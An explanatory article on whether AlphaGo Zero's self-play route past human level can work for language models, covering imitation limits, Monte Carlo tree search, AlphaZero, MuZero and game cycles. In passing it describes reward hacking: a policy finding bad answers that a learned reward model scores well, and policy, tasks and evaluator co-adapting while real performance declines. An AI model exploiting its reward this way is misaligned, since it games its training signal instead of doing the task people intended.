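# Reinforcement learning from self-generated feedback: can AlphaGo Zero's route past human level work for language models?

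## What is the argument?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started from random moves, studied no human games and became stronger than any human player. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that it was so strong because the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Many AI researchers have since argued from this example that if any system has a clear measure of success and a way to improve through its own attempts, there is no reason for its ability to stop at the human level.

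It is an open question whether this lesson carries over to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. David Silver, who helped lead the AlphaGo Zero work, thinks it does. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the case in an essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), and Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state-backed investor, says the company aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

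### Four terms

A **policy** is the rule by which a system chooses what to do next. Barto defines it in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. On an empty Go board, a policy might give one corner point a probability of 30%, another 25%, and points on the edge almost none. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. After "The capital of France is", a good policy gives nearly all the probability to "Paris".

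Training adjusts a model to raise a number called the **reward**. In Go, the reward can be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", it can be 1 for the answer 408 and 0 for any other answer.

**Imitation learning** adjusts the policy to match what an expert did. For example, given a position from a professional's game, it raises the probability of the move the professional played, whether or not that move was good.

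**Reinforcement learning** adjusts the policy according to reward. The system plays from that same position many times, and training raises the probability of the moves that led to wins. Suppose the professional's move was a subtle mistake and the point next to it wins more often. A system trained by imitation will learn the mistake, but reinforcement learning can shift it to the better point if it tries that point often enough to detect the higher win rate.

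### How a language model learns

A language model begins with imitation on an enormous scale. In pretraining, developers feed it text, most of it written by people, and adjust it to predict each next word. The result is a **base model**, which can continue almost any passage but has had no reinforcement learning. Developers then train it further. Typically they have it imitate answers that people wrote as examples. They may also ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its score as a reward. (Some developers let a language model do the comparing, which goes by the name of AI feedback.)

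More recent "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, add reinforcement learning on problems where software can check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual method. A program compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, or runs generated code against tests, so no one has to read each response. This stage of training most resembles AlphaGo Zero's, and most of the hope that language models can pass human level rests on it.

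### The argument in five steps

1. People's own ability tends to limit a system that learns by copying them.
2. A reward computed without human judgement has no such limit.
3. Some procedure turns the current policy into a better one.
4. The procedure can run again and again without the reward losing its meaning.
5. So performance can pass the human level.

### Does copying impose a limit?

The AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), states premise 1 cautiously, saying that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". Roboticists, who often train machines on human demonstrations, sometimes state it more strongly. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls demonstrations an upper bound on the policy's performance.

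"Cannot" is too strong, and a short piece of mathematics shows why. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine *k* experts who all answer the same kinds of question, and a learner with unlimited data that imitates the whole pool perfectly. For each question, the learner's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the learner's reward is an average too:

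R(learner) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert *k*)] / *k*

An average is never larger than its largest member. A perfect imitator in this setting therefore never beats its best teacher.

A model that imitates experts can surpass them if it makes their mistakes less often than they do. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option, and near zero it picks that option every time. If five chess players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise blunder in different ways, a model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the same model always finds it, because the best move is the most common one among the players and the model in effect takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in chess models trained only on games by players below a chosen rating. Models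 limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

There are other ways around the limit. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that copies everyone can copy the right person on each subject. It can also combine a fact that only the lawyer knows with one that only the cryptographer knows to answer a question that neither could. In robotics and games, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) reports a method that outperforms an imperfect demonstrator by inferring a reward from demonstrations ranked without human help. It still describes imitation in general as "typically unable to outperform the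 demonstrator".

So premise 1 holds as a claim about what tends to happen. Voting and choosing the right expert both rely on what someone in the pool already does well, and a vote cannot pick a move that nobody favours. Silver and Sutton point to this limit when they argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. Combining facts from different people is a partial exception, because it can produce an answer that no single expert could give, which is new in a small way. It is unclear how far a model could get by doing only this.

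### What does a reward without human judgement add?

The problem remains when human ratings replace human examples. Silver and Sutton call it "prejudgement" when an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its results. They think this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on a system, because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. A Go teacher who rates each move will give a low rating to a strong move that looks odd. If the reward comes only from the final score, the system is not penalised for the odd move as long as it wins.

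"Without human judgement" can still allow feedback from people. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a person eats a cake and reports whether it tasted good. They count that report as a grounded reward, meaning one that arises from the environment, because it describes a consequence. An expert who rates the cake from its recipe is prejudging it. The premise rules out rewards that depend on somebody recognising the right action in advance.

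Software can check a model's answers against an answer key without a person's help, and the model can reach those answers by methods no person would use. But people or other programs must find the answers first, so this kind of training is limited to questions they have already settled.

A reward with no human ceiling does not by itself produce skill. For example, a reward of 1 for proving a famous open conjecture sets no human limit, but a system whose every attempt scores 0 will learn nothing from it. Learning also requires some source of attempts better than the system's usual ones.

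### Improving, and improving again

In premise 3, that something is a **policy improvement step**. Silver and colleagues describe policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning scheme, as alternating between estimating how well the current policy does from each position and using those estimates to choose better actions. AlphaGo Zero did this with a look-ahead search, which usually chose much stronger moves than the network did alone.

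A language model can gain a similar advantage by attempting a problem many times. Suppose it solves a certain kind of sum three times in ten. It writes ten answers, a checker picks out the correct ones, and training makes those more likely. Next time it may solve four in ten. If all ten answers are wrong, this method has no correct answer to reinforce, so the model doesn't improve.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, which is easy to overlook. A win at Go means the same thing after a million games as after one, but a learned model's score may not keep its meaning as training continues. The model is a proxy for what people want, fitted to examples of good and bad answers. As the policy changes, it may produce answers unlike any of those examples, including bad answers that score well. Yang and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which the policy, the source of its tasks and its evaluator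 all adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines.

Repeated rounds of training also need new data, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that keeps getting stronger will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating it. Self-play addresses this problem because the opponent improves whenever the player does.

Together, the premises support only the claim that the loop can pass human level. Premises 2 to 4 don't mention human ability, so there is no special reason for the loop to stop at human level. It may still stop well short because computing costs too much or the improvement step stops producing gains. Silver and colleagues say only that learning from experience allows systems "in principle" to exceed human capabilities. A sceptic about language models can accept everything that happened in Go and still deny that, for the tasks people care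 about, a language model has the required kind of reward and improvement step.

### What does the system supply for itself?

Saying that a system "teaches itself" does not specify whether it generates its own attempts, the tasks it works on or the reward it receives. A system can generate any of these while people or fixed rules supply the rest.

| Training | Who makes the attempts? | Who sets the tasks? | What decides the reward? |
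|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating professional Go games | People | People | No reward; the target is the human move |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | The model | People | A model fitted to people's comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics with an answer key | The model | People | A program that applies the key |
| AlphaGo Zero | The program | People chose the game; the program was its own opponent | The rules of Go |
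| A model that writes and marks its own exercises | The model | The model | The model |

Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher", which is true in that it supplied its own games and opponent, but its reward came from the rules of Go, which decided who won. Silver and colleagues say they built in perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program used to simulate moves and score finished games, and knowledge of the board's shape and symmetries. They chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for training because it always gives a well-defined score, whereas the usual human conventions do not if a game ends before the players have settled their boundaries. The program had no influence over what counted as winning, a protection that a language model gives up when it marks its own answers.

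Yang and colleagues organise the research on language models along two axes that fit this distinction. Their *reward axis* concerns the evidence used to evaluate behaviour, and runs from a person's verdict on each example to signals that need no human evaluation. Their *experience axis* concerns the tasks and environments from which a model learns, and runs from those that people design to those that the system generates or discovers. Attempts need no axis of their own, because in reinforcement learning the model normally makes them anyway. The survey combines the two axes into a ladder:

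- **L0:** people supply an answer, preference or judgement for every training example.
- **L1:** a reusable evaluator, such as a model trained on human preferences, applies human criteria to many outputs.
- **L2:** the reward comes mainly from elsewhere, for instance from the outcome of a game, from running code, or from agreement among the model's own answers. The tasks still come largely from outside.
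- **L3:** the system also generates, finds or selects its tasks as it learns, within goals and limits that people set.
- **L4:** rewards, tasks and policy develop together in a lasting loop, with people confined to stating what they want, setting safety limits and checking the results independently. The survey presents this level as an ideal.

Mathematics with an answer key that people wrote belongs at L0, even if the marking is automatic, because every new problem needs a new answer from a person. The ladder sorts feedback by who supplies it, not by how reliable it is. L2 therefore includes both the outcome of a game, which the player cannot dispute, and a model's confidence in its own answer, which may be misplaced. For the argument about passing human level, this difference in reliability matters more than the position on the ladder. AlphaGo Zero had a reliable reward, but a language model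 can reach L2 without one.

### What counts as "past human level"?

Where performance has a measure, the phrase can have an exact meaning. Zhang and colleagues say that a model outperforms its experts when its average reward over a set of test cases is higher than that of the best single expert:

R(model) > max [R(expert 1), …, R(expert *k*)]

The same test works for any group of people, whether or not the model learned from them. Using it requires choosing a measure, the test cases and the people to compare against. The choice of people changes what counts as human level, since a program that beats the average club player may still be far weaker than the champion.

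Whether a model outperforms humans can depend entirely on the choice of test cases. Suppose a lawyer scores 95 on legal questions and 35 on cryptography, a cryptographer scores the reverse, and a model scores 80 on both. The model outperforms both people on an even mix of questions, averaging 80 to their 65, but the lawyer is still the better choice for a purely legal problem.

The comparison is easier in Go because opponents can play each other under agreed time limits. Elo ratings also turn their wins and losses into a scale of relative strength. On the scale Silver and colleagues use, a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Because the ratings are relative, a program that has played only copies of itself could climb indefinitely without showing how it compares with people. To show that, it has to play people or an opponent that has played them. AlphaGo Zero played an earlier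 version of AlphaGo, the one that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

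## How did AlphaGo Zero pass human level?

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that evaluated Go positions with a search that looked ahead at possible moves. The search chose better moves than the network did alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the program repeated this cycle over millions of games.

### One network with two outputs

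A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The input to AlphaGo Zero's network was the layout of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour of the player to move. From this the network produced two outputs:

- ***p*, the policy:** a probability for each of 362 options, one for every point on the board and one for passing.
- ***v*, the value:** a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. A value of 1 means a certain win, −1 a certain loss and 0 an even game.

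Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each job. To estimate who was winning, they also played fast, rough games from the current position to the end, called rollouts. AlphaGo Zero did not use rollouts, so its search relied on *v*. Its parameters started as random numbers, so both outputs were useless at first.

### How the search chose a move

Before every move, the program ran a **Monte Carlo tree search** of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation had three steps:

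1. **Select.** Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest score, *Q* + *U*, then do the same from the next position, until the path reaches a position that is new to the search. On the opponent's turns, the score measures what is good for the opponent.
2. **Evaluate.** Run the network once on the new position to get *p* and *v*.
3. **Back up.** Add *v* to the record of every move on the path, with its sign flipped for the other player's moves, and add one to each move's visit count, *N*.

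*Q* is a move's average value over all the simulations that passed through it. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried:

U = constant × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

*P* is the network's probability for the move. The bonus is large while *N*, the move's visit count, is small, so the search first favors moves the network considers probable. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and *Q* matters more.

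Suppose a position has three plausible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C is actually the best, but the network underrates it. Set the constant to 1, and suppose that positions reached through A have an average value of 0.10 and those reached through B have 0.16. After 16 simulations, ten through A and six through B, the scores are:

- A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.32
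- B: 0.16 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.33
- C: 0 + 0.1 × 4/1 = 0.40

An untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, but C's bonus is now big enough to put it ahead, so the next simulation tries it. C turns out to lead to good positions, its *Q* rises, and the search keeps going back to it. After 1,600 simulations the record might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Q | U | Q + U | Share of visits |
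|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.1 | 1,200 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The three scores end up level because any move that scores higher than the others gets more visits, which reduces its bonus. By this stage C has almost no bonus left, so nearly all of its score comes from its value. Its *Q* of 0.22 corresponds to winning about 61% of the time, compared with 55% for A.

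The program turned the visit counts into **search probabilities**, written π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, π was each move's share of the visits, here 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75. The program picked its move at random with those probabilities, which gave it a variety of positions to learn from. After move 30, it played the most visited move.

A search guided by the network could still miss a good move if the network gave it almost no probability. To reduce this risk, the program replaced a quarter of *P* with random noise for the moves available in the current position. This gave every move some chance of being tried, and the search could still reject it.

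### What the network learned from each game

The program played both sides until the game ended, and the rules gave the result *z*, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. It stored every position from the game together with π and with *z* from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

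**(z − v)²** measures the error in predicting the winner. If *v* was 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The result of a single game is a noisy estimate of a position's value, but over many similar positions the error is smallest when *v* equals the average result. For positions that the player wins 60% of the time, that average is 0.2.

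**−π·log p** measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network probability, with the sign reversed. In the example this comes to 1.94. It would fall to its minimum of 0.74 if the network matched the search's probabilities of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, so training raises the network's probability for C from 0.1 towards 0.75, a small step at a time.

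**c‖θ‖²** is regularisation, a small penalty on large parameters that discourages the network from memorising quirks of its training games.

Each move's target probability comes from the search, not the result of the game, so Move C has a target of 0.75 even if the program went on to lose. The result influences later play indirectly, through *v*, which affects which moves later searches prefer. The search gives the network a target probability for every move in every position, which is much more information than one win or loss for a whole game.

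### Why search improves the policy

Silver and colleagues describe the search as a *policy improvement operator*, meaning a procedure that takes in a policy, *p*, and returns a stronger one, π. They describe self-play with search as a *policy evaluation operator*, because playing games with the improved policy and recording the winners shows how good each position is for a player of that strength. Training updates the network with both results, and the next round starts from the updated network.

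The search has several advantages over the network it relies on. It evaluates positions that lie further ahead, and if a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the exact result. It also averages many evaluations, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large number of positions. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose the move with the best evaluation, so a single large error can determine the result of the whole search.

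There is also a theoretical reason to expect improvement. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, note that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of search converges on the value of perfect play as the number of simulations grows. But 1,600 simulations cover a tiny fraction of the possible games of Go, so there is no guarantee of a better choice in any particular position, and the network learns the search's mistakes too.

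AlphaGo Zero therefore had a further check. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, and it began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them. This check measured the actual goal, winning, but only against an earlier version of the program.

The gain from each round was small. Once the network gives C a probability of 0.75, the next search examines C from the start and can spend more of its simulations on what follows it. Silver and Hassabis describe the same process throughout training, in which the program gets slightly stronger, its games improve, and those games produce a more accurate network.

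### Results from the two training runs

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions used against Lee Sedol, with two hours for each player. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

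Self-play accounts for only part of that margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training several networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added roughly another 600.

The second run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games, with a network about twice as deep. This time the opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but its training began with human games, and it also had rollouts and inputs that people had designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move to rate the programs:

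| Program | Elo rating | Training included human games? | Record against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | No | None reported |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No | None reported |

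The researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in calculating these ratings because, they said, the AlphaGo ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was past human level is indirect. It beat Master, which had beaten human professionals. The margins were wide enough that the conclusion is hard to doubt for ordinary play, but AlphaGo Zero could still have had weaknesses that none of these opponents exposed.

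The bottom row of the table shows how much the program still relied on search. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was 2,130 points weaker than the full program, which put it close to AlphaGo Fan and almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee. The network had improved greatly from the random moves it began with, but the program used both the network and the search to beat Master.

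### What if the network had learned from people?

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same loss formula but weighted its terms differently, and the target π gave all the probability to the move the person had played.

The human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

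AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement rather than imitation, and Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The difference was limited, since its network still matched the professionals' moves about half the time. The larger network from the 40-day run, part of a much stronger program, matched them slightly more often, at 51.3%.

The comparison does not show how well a network would play if it learned only from the best professionals, because the KGS games were amateur games. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from choosing moves and how much from judging positions. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table gives it a larger error, 0.207 compared with 0.177. To avoid memorisation, they had given winner prediction only a hundredth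 of its usual weight when training on human games. If the table is right, the human-trained network's poorer *v* may have weakened its search.

The self-play games give some idea of what the program learned beyond copying. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of fundamentals such as which groups of stones can survive. It also discovered *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals had worked out over generations, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early, much later in its training.

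### Why voting does not do the same job

However, the chess models in *Transcendence* outplayed the people they learned from without any reward or search, through what amounted to a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to measure how much the vote improved the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000. The model found Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at the normal temperature and 29.6% of the time near zero temperature. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, with larger gains in a few positions. Even then, it would have lost more often than it won against Stockfish's lowest level.

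The method also stops working as the players improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, so removing the errors by vote reveals the better player. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the players share, and Zhang and colleagues think that a 1500 player does not resemble an error-prone 2000 player in the same way.

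Repeating the vote doesn't help. At near-zero temperature, the first model makes only one choice in each position. A second model that learned perfectly from those choices would make the same ones, so taking its most likely move would change nothing. Repeating AlphaGo Zero's search can help because a more accurate network gives the search better information, which can lead it to a better move. Zhang and colleagues write that their own result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

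### AlphaZero: the same method in other games

AlphaGo Zero might have succeeded because of something particular to Go. DeepMind tested this with **AlphaZero**, a more general version that learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe the main changes:

- AlphaZero predicted an expected result, with 0 for a draw, because chess and shogi games can be drawn.
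- It made no use of symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had turned each Go position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, but a chess position does not keep its meaning when rotated, since pawns move in only one direction.
- It updated a single network continuously and dropped the test against the previous best version.
- It used the same settings for every game, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of training adjustments.

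In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won a major computer championship in 2016. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps as in the three-day run, which was weaker than the 40-day version.

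In chess and shogi, AlphaZero beat programs that were already superhuman and used a very different approach. Stockfish, the chess program, relied on evaluation rules that strong players had designed and tuned, and it searched about 60 million positions a second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which suggests that its network was directing the search to the positions that mattered.

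Self-play replaced human examples with an enormous amount of practice. In the 2017 version of the chess experiment, Silver and colleagues counted 44 million training games. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, even though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

AlphaZero's style of play also supports the argument about prejudgement. Chess teachers give each piece a value and teach beginners not to lose pieces without getting something back. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program gave less weight to these values and would sacrifice pieces early for advantages that appeared much later. A teacher who marked each move by counting pieces might have trained it not to make such sacrifices. In shogi, the champion Yoshiharu Habu observed that the program moved its king to the centre of the board,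 against accepted theory, and kept control of the game.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network had learned nothing about Go. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems often master a specific skill and then fail on slightly modified tasks.

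### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search still needed a perfect simulator. It used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves and to recognise when a game had ended. For most practical problems, nobody can write down rules that exact. **MuZero**, the next program in the series, learned a substitute for the simulator from experience.

MuZero's network converts the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state. For each move the search considers, another part of the network takes the hidden state and the move and produces a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The network then computes *p* and *v* from the new state, and the search continues as before. Training only requires the hidden state to support good predictions of the policy, the value and the reward, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

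MuZero still relied on the real game's rules to determine which moves were legal in the current position and to supply the actual result for training. It learned to predict what would happen and how it would score, but the rules defined what counted as a win.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. They also trained it on 57 Atari games, where its only inputs were the screen images and its own past actions. It beat the previous best system in 42 of the games. On a standard scale, its median score was about 20 times the level of human testers.

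Further tests show how much the search contributed. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without looking ahead. The program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. With the search in place, MuZero improved faster when it ran more simulations per move during training. It learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions.

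Searching longer during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds a move, even though its training searches lasted about a tenth of a second. Across the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this is probably because MuZero's learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

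## Which features of Go did the result depend on?

In Go, chess and shogi, a program can work out the result exactly with almost no computation, and it can use the rules to simulate any move. The list of legal moves is short, both players see the whole board, and one player's win is the other's loss. Self-play adds an opponent who is always about as good as the learner. Systems that lacked one of these features help to show how much AlphaGo Zero depended on it, but most of them lacked several, so the effect of a single feature is rarely easy to isolate.

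### An exact and cheap result

A computer can score a finished game of Go in a fraction of a second, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games. The other game-playing systems in this section also had exact results. The usual example of a system without exact results is a language model trained on human preferences.

Even in Go, a small change to the reward can separate it from the goal. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, describe a program called QZero. They wanted it to fight for every point even after the game was decided, so they made the reward depend on the winning margin:

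r = ±[5 + 2 log₁₀(1 + margin)]

The reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss. A win by half a point earns 5.35, and a win by 99.5 points earns 9.0. Suppose the program can choose between a certain win by half a point and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning by 99.5 points and a 20% chance of losing by half a point. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 9.0 − 0.2 × 5.35 = 6.13 on average, which is more than 5.35, so a program maximising this reward would gamble, even though it would lose one game in five. Liu and Wang do not report that QZero played this way, and such extreme choices are probably rare. This conflict between maximising reward and winning cannot arise when every win earns +1 and every loss earns −1.

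### A perfect simulator

AlphaGo Zero needed a Go simulator for its search, while MuZero searched with a simulator it had learned. QZero used no look-ahead search in training or play.

QZero's network gives each of the 362 options a value, *Q*, which estimates the final reward after that move. The program plays both sides and stores what happened in a memory of 150 million steps. Training then draws steps from the memory at random, which is the "experience replay" of the title, and moves each *Q* towards a target. Leaving out a term that encourages varied play, the target is:

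target = reward − value of the next position for the opponent

Only the last move of a game earns a reward, so information about who won has to pass back to the opening one move at a time. This learning was hard to start because a randomly initialized network produces random targets. In all three of Liu and Wang's first attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Training first on the final results solved the problem in three out of three attempts. AlphaGo Zero avoided it by always training its value output on the actual result.

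After five months, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, based on the original AlphaGo's network playing without search, at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network, also without search, was about 1,000 points stronger than QZero. Liu and Wang put top professionals at around 3,600 to 3,800.

So self-play without search has produced a strong player, though not a superhuman one. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the missing search, because QZero trained on only seven graphics cards, a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware, and was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it.

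### Few legal moves and nothing hidden

A Go player has at most 362 options each turn, so a program that starts by choosing moves at random will find good ones often enough to learn from them. It can also judge a position from the board alone, because the opponent has no hidden information.

StarCraft II, a real-time war game, has neither advantage. A player commands many units at once, which gives roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and sees only the areas near their own forces. DeepMind's program for the game, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster level in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This placed it among the best human players, a weaker result than AlphaGo Zero's.

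AlphaStar also needed help that AlphaGo Zero did not. It began by imitating human games, because random commands almost never produce a working army, and a penalty kept it from straying too far from human play during reinforcement learning. It then trained in a **league**, a large pool of current and past versions of the program. Some members, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the others so that the main players could correct them.

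The league was there because strategies in StarCraft tend to counter one another. An early attack beats an opponent who spends everything on the economy. Heavy defences beat the early attack, and a player who invests in the economy outgrows one who builds heavy defences. A program that trains only against its latest self can cycle through these strategies without getting any better.

### Two players with opposed interests

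When two players have exactly opposed interests and take each side equally often, there is a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium strategy, that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. A program that found it through self-play would not need to know how people play.

This guarantee does not hold in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances and reveal their moves simultaneously. How well a strategy works there depends on the conventions the other players follow. Similarly, drivers who taught themselves might settle on the left side of the road and drive well among themselves, but crash in France, where everyone else drives on the right.

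Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem in 2021, using a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. They trained a program entirely by self-play and found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had started from human games. Their next program, Diplodocus, used human-regularised self-play. In outline, it maximised:

expected reward − λ × (distance from a policy that imitates people)

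If λ is 0, the method is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, it is imitation. At values in between, the program can improve on human play while fitting in with human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, but they used human data to learn what the other players would expect.

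### An opponent at the right level

A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results. Self-play keeps the odds near even, so each result is informative. But self-play only leads to stronger play if a version that beats the previous one is also better in general.

In rock-paper-scissors, each version of a program can beat the one before it without the program making any progress. If one version plays rock, the next learns paper, the next scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. A game is *transitive* if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C, and *non-transitive* if such cycles occur.

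*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, widest in the middle, and narrower again towards perfect play, where skill matters more than style.

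The proof that the middle can be enormous uses deliberately constructed cycles. Players use their first moves as a code to announce which strategy they are following, then play so that the winner matches a table agreed in advance. This can produce any pattern of wins and losses, as long as the players can finish the code while each can still either win or lose. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits of code, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These are not strategies a sensible person would play, and the proof does not establish how often ordinary players fall into cycles.

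Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, with about 1,000 automated players for most of them. They started with a small population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies. Above a critical size, almost all populations reached the strongest strategy, because each newcomer had to do well against many styles at once. Records of human play show a similar shape. *JiangJun* (2023) analyses more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and finds the most cycling at middle ratings.

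On this account, search or human examples can start a program above the widest part of the spinning top, where it needs fewer kinds of opponent. That would explain why AlphaGo Zero could train against a single opponent. Silver and colleagues report that its training showed none of the oscillations that earlier research on self-play had suggested. The explanation is plausible, but Czarnecki and colleagues could test Go only on a 3×3 board.

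### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

If cycles become rarer among the strongest players, a superhuman Go program should rarely lose to a weak player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

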